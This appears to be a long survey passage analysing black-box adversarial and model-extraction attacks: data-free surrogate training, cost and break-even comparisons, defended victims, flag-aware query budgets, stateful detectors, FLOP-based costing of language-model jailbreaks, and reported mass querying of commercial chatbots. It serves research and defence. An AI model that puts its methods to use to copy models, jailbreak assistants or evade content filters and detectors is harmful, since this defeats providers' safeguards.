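The surrogate learns little from images on which it already agrees with the victim. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, therefore train the generator to find disagreement and the surrogate to remove it:

$$\max_G \min_S \; d\big(V(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $G$ the generator, $V$ the victim and $S$ the surrogate. If the victim returns only labels, the distance $d$ is the surrogate's cross-entropy with the victim's label. If the victim returns probabilities, $d$ is the size of the difference between the two models' probabilities. Truong and colleagues use the same kind of objective with a different $d$.

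The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator competes with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The real images give a GAN's generator a fixed target. Without them, the target changes with every update to the surrogate, because each update changes which images the surrogate and the victim disagree about. The generator may also produce only a narrow range of images that the victim assigns to a few classes, so the surrogate never learns the others.

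Zhou and colleagues try to prevent this by giving the generator a separate branch for each class. They pick a class $n$ at random and train the generator to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_G = e^{-d(V,S)} + 0.2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(G(z,n)),\, n\big)$$

The first term falls as disagreement grows but flattens near zero, so the generator gains less and less from increasing the disagreement further. The second term favours images that the surrogate assigns to class $n$. The victim's predictions would be more reliable, but the attacker can't back-propagate through the victim, so the term uses the surrogate's predictions, which become more reliable as it trains.

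The table shows how often adversarial examples made on these surrogates fooled the victim. Zhou and colleagues made the examples with an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, using only images that the victim had classified correctly. The last column gives the result for a surrogate trained on the real dataset.

| Victim | Victim returns | DaST surrogate's accuracy | Success with DaST | Success with real data |
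|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Probabilities | 97.82% | 96.36% | 85.70% |
| MNIST network | Labels | 83.95% | 64.61% | 85.70% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Probabilities | 25.15% | 59.71% | 59.18% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Labels | 20.35% | 28.42% | 59.18% |
| MNIST model on Microsoft Azure | Probabilities | 79.35% | 96.42% | 66.25% |
| MNIST model on Microsoft Azure | Labels | 90.75% | 98.35% | 66.25% |

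On CIFAR-10, the DaST surrogates were little more accurate than guessing, which would give 10%. The one trained on probabilities still produced adversarial examples that worked as well as the real-data surrogate's, though its changes to the images were about 17% larger. The surrogate's architecture made a much bigger difference. Attacks succeeded 93.13% of the time with a VGG-13 surrogate, a close relative of the VGG-16 victim, but only 31.70% of the time with ResNet-18. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't count on the higher rate.

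The Azure victim was the example model from a Microsoft tutorial, with 91.93% accuracy on MNIST. DaST sent it 20 million queries, which would take 23 days at ten per second. The Boundary Attack, which needs no surrogate, fooled the same model on every image with about 671 queries each, changing the images by a similar amount. On these figures, DaST saves queries only for an attacker with more than about 30,000 images to attack. When the victim returned probabilities, DaST's success rate levelled off after two million queries, which lowers the break-even point to about 3,000 images.

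An attacker with a few real examples would have avoided most of this work. Papernot and colleagues fooled Amazon's digit classifier about as often with 100 real digits and 6,400 queries, although they allowed larger changes to the images.

Zhou and colleagues argue that DaST's queries would be harder to trace than those of a direct attack, because every image is different. They didn't test this against a detector.

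### Estimating the victim's part of the gradient

To train the generator to make images that cause more disagreement, the attacker needs to know how changing an image affects both models' outputs. The attacker can compute this for the surrogate by back-propagation. In simulated distillation, the attacker also owns the teacher and could do the same for it, but an attacker can only query a deployed victim.

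Truong and colleagues use the victim's answers to estimate the missing part, the gradient with respect to the image, and back-propagate from there to the generator's parameters. The generator has millions of parameters, too many to get a useful estimate of the gradient with respect to them directly. As in NES, they average over $m$ random directions, but they compare each changed image with the unchanged one, so the estimate takes $m+1$ queries per image.

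Truong and colleagues set $m$ to 1, so each gradient estimate used one random direction. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a direction typically has a cosine of less than 0.02 with the true gradient, but the method reverses it whenever it points the wrong way. This weak signal was enough to train the surrogate. When they deliberately flipped the estimate half of the time, the surrogate's accuracy never passed 20%.

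Better estimates were not worth their price. The attack trains the surrogate for five steps for every generator step, so the share of queries that goes directly to training the surrogate is

$$r = \frac{5}{5 + (m+1)}$$

This is 71% with one direction ($m=1$) and 31% with ten ($m=10$). The surrogate reached 85% accuracy after about 10 million queries with $m=1$ and 20 million with $m=10$.

The choice of $d$ mattered more. Distillation normally uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the surrogate's probabilities are close to the victim's, this divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them, so its gradient is the gap multiplied by the rate at which the gap changes. Both shrink as the surrogate improves, and the generator soon has almost nothing to learn from. Truong and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between the logits:

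$$d = \sum_i |v_i - s_i|$$

The gradient of this sum depends on how fast the gap changes but not on its size, so it fades more slowly.

Most services return probabilities, whose logarithms give the logits only up to a constant. In the networks tested, the logits of an image averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability recovers the logits almost exactly. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries. It reached 73.2% without the correction to the logits, and 76.7% with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss. Another ten million queries raised the best result only to 89.9%.

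On SVHN, two million queries gave 95.2%, against the victim's 96.2%. This is less impressive than it looks, because noise alone had given 84%.

Truong and colleagues report accuracy rather than agreement with the victim, but accuracy puts bounds on agreement. If the victim is right on 95.5% of test images and the surrogate on 88.1%, they give the same label on between 83.6% and 92.6% of them. These figures don't measure how well adversarial examples would transfer, and the DaST results suggest that accuracy predicts this poorly.

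The query counts also leave out the runs needed to tune the attack, and early experiments suggested that the result was sensitive to the settings. Truong and colleagues rebuilt MAZE, a similar method from the same year, and got 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, lower than its developers had reported.

### Giving the generator a different aim

Gradient estimation takes many queries, and *CaBaGe* (2024) points out that it does poorly when the victim returns only labels. According to *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, later methods avoid gradient estimation by giving the generator an objective that doesn't involve the victim's gradient.

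Three papers at the 2022 computer-vision conference CVPR took this route. One, *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang et al.), attributed the unstable training to competition between the generator and the surrogate, and had the two networks cooperate instead. Another, *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-Box Attack* (Sun et al.), trained the generator to make images of different classes more alike while varying the images within each class. Images that resemble several classes probably lie near the victim's decision boundaries, which are the most important thing for a surrogate to copy when it is used to make adversarial examples.

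The third method, DFMS, trains its generator as a full GAN, using artificial pictures of random shapes on coloured backgrounds instead of real photographs. It also rewards the generator for spreading its images evenly over the surrogate's classes. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* ranks DFMS's surrogates as the most accurate until then, but objects that an attack that starts from prepared pictures is not truly data-free.

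DisGUIDE trains two surrogates, and trains a generator to produce images on which they disagree. When they disagree, at least one of them must differ from the victim. The attacker has the parameters of both surrogates, so it can compute the whole gradient without querying the victim. However, the generator is not rewarded for images on which both surrogates make the same mistake. DisGUIDE also saves queries by reusing the victim's earlier answers in training.

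IDEAL needs only one surrogate. It trains the generator on the entropy of the surrogate's prediction, which measures how evenly the surrogate spreads its probability over the classes, and sends the victim the images the surrogate classifies most confidently. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) credits this with needing far fewer queries than gradient estimation, but warns that training any generator from scratch takes considerable computing time. The added hours on a graphics card offset some of the saving in queries.

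### Inputs from diffusion models

A diffusion model already trained on a large collection of photographs can replace the generator. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attacker who uses a commercial image-generation service to make varied, high-resolution pictures, has the victim label them, and trains a surrogate on the labelled pictures. The method works with a limited number of queries and needs only the victim's labels. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) includes in its survey of the field an attack by Hondru and Ionescu that also combines diffusion-made images with distillation to extract a model with few calls.

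This removes the unstable contest, and the attacker uses no queries to train a generator. The pictures should also be much closer to the victim's training data than a generator's early output, and the CIFAR-100 result shows how much that can help. But the attacker still relies indirectly on the real photographs used to train the diffusion model. The approach should work best for objects that are common in public photographs. It helps less against models trained on rare or private images, which were the original reason for developing attacks that need no data.

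### Distilling the victim around one image

To make one adversarial example, an attacker needs a surrogate that is accurate only near one image. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, train such a local surrogate and claim that the attack is guaranteed to succeed within a fixed number of rounds. For an image $x$ that the victim classifies correctly, the attack works as follows:

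1. The attacker draws 10,000 images at random from a held-out dataset, keeps the 299 closest to $x$, adds $x$ itself and has the victim label them.
2. The attacker trains a small surrogate, a ResNet-18, on the answers.
3. Three gradient steps on the surrogate produce an image $z_j$ that the surrogate gets wrong, in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\delta$.
4. The attacker submits $z_j$ to the victim. If the victim gets it wrong too, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, $z_j$ and the victim's label join the training set.
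5. The attacker shrinks the search region to the images near $z_j$, with a radius of $t$ times the distance between $z_j$ and the previous attempt, and returns to step 2. The factor $t$ is 0.99.

The attack therefore needs no generator, but it does need images of roughly the right kind.

The guarantee depends on two properties of the surrogate. On every training image, it must give the victim's label a lead of more than $2\varepsilon$ in probability over any other label. Its outputs must also change by at most $\gamma$ per unit of change in the pixel values. Chistyakova and Pautov further assume that step 3 always finds an image that the surrogate gets wrong. The attack must then succeed by the time the number of rounds $n$ satisfies

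$$t^{\,n-1}\,\delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

To see why, suppose the victim has classified every attempt correctly. The search region eventually becomes so small that no surrogate output can change by $\varepsilon$ within it. The surrogate has learned the correct label for the last failed attempt, so it must give the correct label to every image in the region. Step 3 would then find nothing, contrary to the assumption. The victim must therefore have misclassified an earlier attempt.

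This proof depends almost entirely on the assumption about step 3. If the victim has no adversarial example within $\delta$ of the original, a surrogate that keeps learning the correct labels will eventually have none for step 3 to find, and the guarantee will no longer apply. The attacker can't tell in advance whether this will happen. Pautov (2026) makes the assumption explicit in later slides, also titled *Contract And Conquer*, which require adversarial examples to exist for both models in every shrunken region. The slides also require a limit on how fast the difference between the two models' outputs can change, which nobody can check without the victim's parameters. The theorem therefore limits how long the search takes if the required adversarial examples exist, but it can't prove that an untested model is vulnerable.

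The limit is also too loose to explain the experimental results. With the illustrative values $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.25$, the original formula gives a maximum of 230 further rounds after the first, and the slides' version gives 758. In the ImageNet experiments, the attacker had 500 queries per image and used 300 of them for the initial training set. Submitting ten candidates at a time left about 20 rounds, over which the proof guarantees only that the radius shrinks by 18%.

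The experiments used 100 images per victim. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet when the victim returned only labels. Sign-OPT is another decision-based attack from 2020. The times come from Pautov's slides.

| Attack | Queries per image | Seconds per image | Average largest change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract And Conquer | 488 | 17.3 | 0.153 |
| GeoDA | 525 | 20.1 | 0.180 |
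| HopSkipJump, limiting the largest change | 500 | 4.6 | 0.361 |
| Sign-OPT | 548 | 12.7 | 0.551 |

All four attacks succeeded on every image, but the comparison counted the rivals' successes at any distance from the original, so their success rates are not very informative. Contract And Conquer's images were clearly closer to the originals than those of two of its three rivals, but its lead over GeoDA was small compared with the variation between images. On ViT-B, a vision transformer, Contract And Conquer took 489 queries and 17.9 seconds, and the largest change it made to each image averaged 0.165, compared with 0.190 for GeoDA.

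The query averages are close to the limit because, after a success, the attack restarts with a smaller $\delta$ and uses its remaining queries to look for a closer example. The average of 488 therefore includes queries made after the first success. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, Chistyakova and Pautov report 291 queries under a limit of 300. That is fewer than the 300 labels the method nominally starts with, so they must have used a smaller training set there or counted differently.

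The comparison leaves out some strong competing attacks, including SurFree and RayS. DPAttack, tested separately, fooled a ResNet-50 on 92% of images within 500 queries while changing no pixel value by more than 0.05, about a third of Contract And Conquer's average. It didn't require training a model or collecting other images. With Contract And Conquer, the attacker also has to train a new local surrogate for every image, which removes the usual advantage of having a surrogate.

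### Mass querying of commercial language models

Companies that sell access to large language models reported extraction on a much larger scale in 2026. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told two US senators that accounts run by Alibaba's Qwen team had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, or about 26 a day for each of the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic counted, a rate that a busy human user could reach.

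These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and the alleged aim in each case was to copy capabilities such as coding, reasoning and tool use. The figures therefore indicate only how much querying it takes to imitate a language model. They aren't directly comparable with the 20 million queries that Truong and colleagues used on a ten-class image classifier, because one answer from a language model can run to pages of text.

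The reports bear on Zhou and colleagues' argument that varied queries are hard to trace. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns partly because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, all targeting one narrow skill. It linked the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, none of which requires similar queries. Blocking the accounts was harder. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers. One reseller allegedly ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the extraction traffic with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

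## Fair comparisons of the two approaches, 2021 to 2026

DPAttack fooled an ImageNet classifier on 92% of images with at most 500 queries each. Papernot and colleagues used a surrogate to fool Google's digit classifier on 97% of images after 6,400 queries in total. These two results don't show which approach is more efficient. DPAttack could change each pixel value by only 5% of its range, while the surrogate attack could change it by 30%, and the ImageNet classifier had 1,000 classes instead of ten. The 6,400 queries also covered 10,000 images, and the count excludes the time spent training the surrogate.

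### Giving every attack the same resources

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a type of review whose name stands for "systematization of knowledge", sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what each one assumes. (Suya also led the 2019 study of hybrid attacks.) They ask four questions about the attacker:

- Can the attacker query the victim before submitting the finished example?
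- Does the victim return only a label, the scores of its top few classes, or all the scores?
- How closely do the attacker's data resemble the victim's training data?
- Are there enough data to train a useful model?

They treat pretrained models as a separate resource, because a model trained on data like the victim's gives an attacker much of the benefit of having that data.

Most of the 164 attacks fall into a few categories. The review found almost no attacks for an attacker who has plenty of data that only partly resembles the victim's, although this is probably the most common situation in practice. Only one attack was designed for victim models that return their top few scores, as many commercial services do.

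An attack that uses more information isn't always stronger. Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a victim model that returned only its top label and that label's score. Their adaptation of the Square Attack clearly beat the existing version of NES for this setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly beat both. A fair test of a new attack therefore has to include older attacks that need less information.

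A fair comparison also has to let the older attacks use whatever the new one uses. ODS-RGF, a hybrid attack, uses the gradients of four surrogate models to choose its search directions. Its developers compared it with the Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could. They first made a transfer example for each image, then ran the Square Attack only on the images where transfer failed.

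| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | Four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as its rival in the original comparison, but more than ten times as many when both had equal access to the surrogates. In this test, a plain transfer attempt provided most of the benefit of surrogates, and the more elaborate use of their gradients was a poor substitute for it. The table doesn't show whether an attacker should train surrogates, because all four were already trained.

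### Equal running time

A transfer attack sends no queries while it prepares an example, so researchers usually compare such attacks after the same number of gradient steps, often ten when the goal is any wrong label and 40 when it is a specific one. Suya and colleagues object that real attackers have no reason to stop at a fixed number of steps. They instead ran 11 transfer attacks for 30 minutes on each batch of five ImageNet images.

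Comparing attacks at equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps changed their ranking. Against DenseNet-201, a standard convolutional network, the MIDI-FGSM attack did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast and did better when both had the same time. When it ran for long enough, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, still in less time than the slowest attacks needed for 40 steps.

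An attacker who watches only the surrogates can't tell when to stop, a problem that white-box attackers don't have. The examples fooled the surrogates almost at once, while success against the victim went on rising for hundreds of seconds. Against an adversarially trained victim, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates kept rising until the end. A few queries to the victim would help, but then the attack would no longer be query-free.

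Direct attacks also rank differently when they are given equal running time instead of equal queries. BayesOpt fits a statistical model to all the victim's answers so far and uses it to choose each new query. It fooled Inception-v3 more often than RayS when both had the same small number of queries, but RayS did much better when both had the same running time on the attacker's computer. This is because BayesOpt's calculations grow rapidly as answers accumulate. BayesOpt appeared a year after RayS at the same conference, and its developers had not compared the two.

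Some tests are too easy to separate good attacks from bad ones. The Square Attack's first query, a random pattern, alone fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images. Suya and colleagues recommend harder tests that use chosen target labels, smaller permitted changes and adversarially trained models.

### A break-even example

Suppose training a surrogate takes a one-time total of 6,400 queries, the number Papernot and colleagues used in several tests, and 84% of the adversarial examples made with it fool the victim model. Suppose also that a direct attack on the same model, with the same limit on changes to each input, takes 500 queries per input and succeeds on 95% of inputs. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a single experiment.

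The direct attack takes 500/0.95, or about 526, queries per success, however many inputs there are. For $n$ inputs, the surrogate attack takes

$$\frac{6{,}400 + n}{0.84\,n}$$

queries per success, including one query to submit each finished example. With five inputs this is 1,525, and with 100 it is 77. In general, if $Q$ is the surrogate's one-off cost, $q$ the direct attack's cost per input, and $p_S$ and $p_D$ the two success rates, the costs per success are equal when

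$$n = \frac{Q}{q\,p_S/p_D - 1} = \frac{6{,}400}{500 \times 0.84/0.95 - 1} \approx 14.5$$

The surrogate is therefore cheaper from about 15 inputs. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| No change | 15 inputs |
| Only 10% of the surrogate's examples transfer | 124 inputs |
| The direct attack takes 20 queries per input | 384 inputs |
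| Training the surrogate takes 4 million queries | About 9,070 inputs |
| The attacker downloads a suitable surrogate | The first input |

DPAttack took about 20 queries per successful attack on commercial image-labelling services. According to Suya and colleagues, DisGUIDE uses at least four million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier without real data. Using both figures in the formula raises the break-even point to about 240,000 inputs.

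The number of queries per success does not measure how many inputs each attack solves. At 100 inputs, the direct attack uses nearly seven times as many queries per success as the surrogate attack, but it leaves five inputs unsolved, compared with 16 for the surrogate attack. An attacker who needs those 16 inputs can run the direct attack on them. If they are no harder than other inputs, total success rises to 99.2% and the break-even point stays at 14.5 inputs, because each extra success takes 526 queries, the same as with the direct attack alone. Inputs on which transfer fails are probably harder than average.

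Training time can matter more than the queries. Suppose each answer takes a tenth of a second, the attacker sends queries one at a time, and training takes an hour. The surrogate takes 4,240 seconds to prepare, while the direct attack takes 50 seconds per input. The break-even point rises from 15 inputs to 96, and each further hour of training adds about 82 inputs.

The same hour makes little difference to an attacker who is short of money rather than time. Juuti and colleagues estimated that 20,000 queries to Google's service would cost $26, or $0.0013 per query. At that price, and an assumed $2 an hour to rent a graphics card, the surrogate costs $10.32 to prepare and the direct attack costs $0.65 per input. The two approaches then break even at 18 inputs.

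A downloaded surrogate needs no one-off queries or training. In the example, it uses fewer queries than the direct attack as long as more than about 0.2% of its examples transfer. A surrogate with a transfer rate that low would be nearly useless on its own, so the transfer rate matters more than the query count when judging a downloaded surrogate.

### Defended victims

Transfer rates measured on ordinary classifiers can fall sharply when the victim model was adversarially trained. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 14 black-box attacks against models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. It used 5,000 ImageNet images, allowed each pixel value to change by at most 4/255 (about 1.6% of its range) and counted any change of label as a success.

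The table shows five of the attacks. The first three used surrogates without adversarial training. Swin-L is a large vision transformer whose developers combined adversarial training with extensive pretraining and data augmentation. The last row is AutoAttack, a standard white-box test.

| Attack | Resources | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
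| LGV | One surrogate, no queries | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | Ten surrogates and queries | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | Four surrogates and queries | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | Scores, no surrogate | Over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip | Labels, no surrogate | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| AutoAttack | The victim's parameters | Not given | 43.8% | 26.0% |

On four of the strongest defended models, including Swin-L, the Square Attack succeeded on 8.6% to 8.9% of images, while no attack with standard surrogates exceeded 1.5%. SignFlip, which queries the victim but uses only its labels, had little more success than the surrogate attacks, so the Square Attack's advantage depends on access to the victim's scores as well as on querying it directly.

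These results would move the break-even point a long way. If 1.3% of a surrogate's examples transfer and the direct attack succeeds on 8.7% of images at 500 queries each, the 6,400-query surrogate needs fewer queries per success once there are more than about 87 inputs. But on 87 inputs it would succeed only about once, while the direct attack would succeed seven or eight times.

A model that resists white-box attacks well doesn't always resist transfer attacks equally well. One victim model, which combined a defended model with an undefended one, ranked second on RobustBench but did worse against several transfer attacks than much older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its undefended component made the same mistakes as the attackers' undefended surrogates.

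### Matching the surrogate to the victim

The developers of defended models often publish them, and an attacker can download them as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues repeated their tests with adversarially trained surrogates. The results for BASES and for GHOST, a transfer attack that uses one surrogate, were:

| Attack | Surrogates | Undefended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | Standard | 81.08% | 1.26% |
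| BASES | Adversarially trained | 17.94% | 12.55% |
| GHOST | Standard | 49.36% | 0.53% |
| GHOST | Adversarially trained | 17.95% | 8.16% |

BASES overtook the Square Attack on Swin-L when it used matching surrogates. Across all surrogate-based attacks, adversarially trained surrogates raised the success rate against defended victims by an average of 6.42 percentage points and lowered it against the undefended victim by 35.19 points.

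This may be because defended models have similar gradients. Over 1,000 images, the gradients of defended victims were closer in direction to those of defended surrogates than to those of standard ones, even when the architectures were quite different. The match in the BASES test was unusually close, though, because one of its surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L from the same developers, trained in the same way. An attacker targeting a private model might not find a surrogate this similar.

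In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) reached a different conclusion about undefended victims. They made adversarial examples on four small architectures, each with and without adversarial training, and tested them on eight larger ones. They allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the limit used by Djilani and colleagues. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet images, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

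| Surrogates | Adversarially trained victims | Standard victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better than standard surrogates by 35 percentage points against defended victims and by six points against standard victims.

The larger limit probably explains much of the disagreement. Adversarial training removes a model's sensitivity to many small changes, so attacks built on a surrogate trained this way tend to alter larger and more visible features of the image. With a limit of 4/255, such changes may be too weak to fool an ordinary victim model, while attacks built on a standard surrogate exploit fragile patterns that both models share. The two studies also used different attacks and forms of adversarial training, so confirming this explanation would require a test that varied only the limit.

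Awad and colleagues also conclude from the lowest figure in the table, 13.16%, that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to one another. The figures alone don't show this, because adversarial training often lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary images, so the defended victims may have been less accurate before the attack. Comparing two kinds of surrogate on the same victims avoids this problem, and so does counting changed labels, as Djilani and colleagues did.

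An attacker choosing a surrogate therefore needs to know whether the victim model is defended. A wrong guess hurts the attack when the limit is tight, as it did for the hybrid attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Queries that raise alarms

So far every query has counted equally. For a filter that blocks explicit images, an input that the filter catches can lead to a suspended account, while one that it passes attracts no attention. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, therefore give the two kinds of query different prices:

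$$\text{total cost} = c^{*} N_{\text{flagged}} + N_{\text{unflagged}}$$

An unflagged query counts as one query and a flagged one as $c^{*}$ queries. In ordinary query counts, $c^{*} = 1$. Earlier research on "stealthy" attacks tried only to reduce flagged queries, which amounts to counting unflagged ones as zero.

Both assumptions can be badly wrong. About half of the queries in a standard decision-based attack are flagged, because the search keeps crossing the boundary between the two classes. Salmani and colleagues give the example of the social network X, which they say allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after five to ten violations. A standard attack would therefore lose its account after about 20 posts. A stealthy attack might make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts, but the unflagged ones would use up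 about 400 if the attacker needed a new account whenever one reached its daily limit.

They report that their own direct attacks, which adjust the balance of queries to $c^{*}$, improve on earlier ones by up to 40% in some settings. They didn't compare these attacks with surrogate-based ones, but their formula can be applied to the break-even example.

If $c^{*} = 100$ and half of the direct attack's 500 queries are flagged, attacking each input is equivalent to making 25,250 unflagged queries. If half of the surrogate's 6,400 training inputs are also flagged, its one-off total rises by the same factor and the break-even point stays at about 15 inputs. If only a tenth are flagged, the break-even point falls to about three. The attacker can't reduce that share indefinitely, because a surrogate trained on few flagged inputs may learn the boundary poorly.

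A downloaded surrogate has the greatest advantage here. For 100 inputs, only the 16 failed examples would be flagged, compared with 25,000 queries in the direct attack.

### Looking for runs of similar queries

A service can use a stateful detector, which stores past queries and checks for runs of similar ones. Direct attacks produce these runs because they repeatedly adjust the same image. But harmless users also send similar images. For example, a security camera can send thousands of nearly identical frames.

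Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second check. Their detector collects runs of similar queries, then tests whether each of the victim's scores in a run depends on earlier ones. An attack uses each answer to choose its next query, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. Scores for camera frames should vary without this pattern. The service can run this check even if it shows customers only labels.

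One paper compared its own detector with Blacklight, an earlier one that checks only similarity. The test mixed the first 50 queries of an attack into 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera frames. The table gives averages over five attacks, including HopSkipJump and the Square Attack.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: false alarms |
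|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera frames. The second check removes nearly all of them without letting attacks through.

A false-alarm rate of 6% could still be too high for a busy service. Lee and colleagues define the rate in two ways, but their figures only make sense if it is the share of harmless queries that the detector flags. By that definition, 6% of 7,000 harmless queries is 420 false alarms, compared with 50 attack queries. The test contained far more near-identical images than most services would receive, so the rate in ordinary use might be lower. In a separate test on whole runs of 50 queries, the detector raised no false alarms.

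On average, the detector recognised attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. If a service closed an account once it detected an attack, a 500-query attack on one ImageNet image would need about 11 accounts. DPAttack might finish before being detected, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it. A transferred example takes only one query, so there is no series of similar queries to detect. The queries used to train a surrogate could be detected, particularly if the attacker makes them by repeatedly altering a few seed images, as Papernot and colleagues did.

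Attackers have responded to such detectors by making related queries look less alike. Lee and colleagues found that Blacklight's quick similarity check could miss similar queries, and they added secret randomness to their own check to make it harder to fool. They report that their check withstood one attack designed to adapt to detectors, because the changes needed to avoid detection also made the attack fail. Other attackers may adapt in other ways, so this result is weaker evidence than the results for ordinary attacks.

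### Counting operations

Running time depends on the hardware, and query counts don't reflect that a query to a large model takes far more computing than a query to a small one. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures attacks in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. It studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse.

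One forward pass, in which a model with $P$ parameters processes $L$ tokens (short pieces of text), takes about

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2PL$$

operations. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 300 tokens, this is 4.8 trillion. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which costs about twice as much, so a gradient step takes about three forward passes. The cost of one step of an attack is the sum over every model involved, including the victim, any model the attacker runs, and a judge model that decides whether the answer counts as a success.

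If $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$, the average cost of $M$ attempts with at most $\lambda$ steps each is

$$\bar{C}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{t=1}^{\min(\lambda,\,t_i)} c_t$$

where $t_i$ is the step at which attempt $i$ first succeeds, or $\lambda$ if it never does. Failed attempts count in full, unlike in the many query averages that cover only successes. Plotting the success rate against $\bar{C}$ shows how much each further operation gains, and the main summary figure is the cost at which the success rate first reaches 50%. If an attack never gets there, that cost is infinite.

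This last rule is useful for judging surrogates. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed prompts on a small surrogate and transferred them to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model standing in for a private one. The success rate rose quickly, then levelled off at 15%. More computation on the surrogate didn't raise it, so the amount needed to reach 50% was infinite, even though each step took little. In the image example, the same rule would give the surrogate a value of infinity for any target above 84%.

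It is less certain how much computation the transfer took. The results give the surrogate half a billion parameters, but the description of the experiment names a model with 8 billion, which would take about 16 times as many operations per step. Some of the reported totals also look too low. By the formula, a judge with 8 billion parameters takes 32 trillion operations to read 2,000 tokens, yet one attack reportedly reached 50% success after 8.2 trillion in all. The accounting method is sound, but these discrepancies make the exact totals unreliable.

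Counting operations also allows a surrogate's training to be added to its queries. In the image example, suppose the unit is one forward pass through the victim and the surrogate is the same size as the victim. Labelling the training set takes 6,400 units, and training on it for ten epochs takes 6,400 × 10 × 3, or 192,000. If each adversarial example requires ten gradient steps and one query, it takes 31 units, compared with 500 for the direct attack. The break-even point rises from 15 inputs to about 480. With a surrogate a tenth of the victim's size, it is about 60.

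This sum counts the victim's computing as the attacker's, although the service does that work and bills for it at its own price. The formula would also miss computation outside forward and backward passes, such as the statistical model that takes up most of BayesOpt's running time. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations also leaves out memory, delays and how much of the work can run in parallel. A direct attack is harder to run in parallel because it has to wait for one answer before choosing the next query, whereas an attacker training a surrogate can send a whole batch at once.

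## Results on other tasks, 2023 to 2026

Image classifiers are convenient targets because they have a fixed list of classes, an attacker can change each pixel by as little as 1/255 of its range, and anyone can download models trained on the same public photographs. Other targets often lack one of these features. Chat assistants answer in sentences, words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and an attacker trying to evade a network monitor controls only some of the measurements it reads.

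### Commercial systems that read images

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text. It usually contains an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) for the language model to process. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Several versions are public, so an attacker can use them as surrogates for a private system's encoder without training anything.

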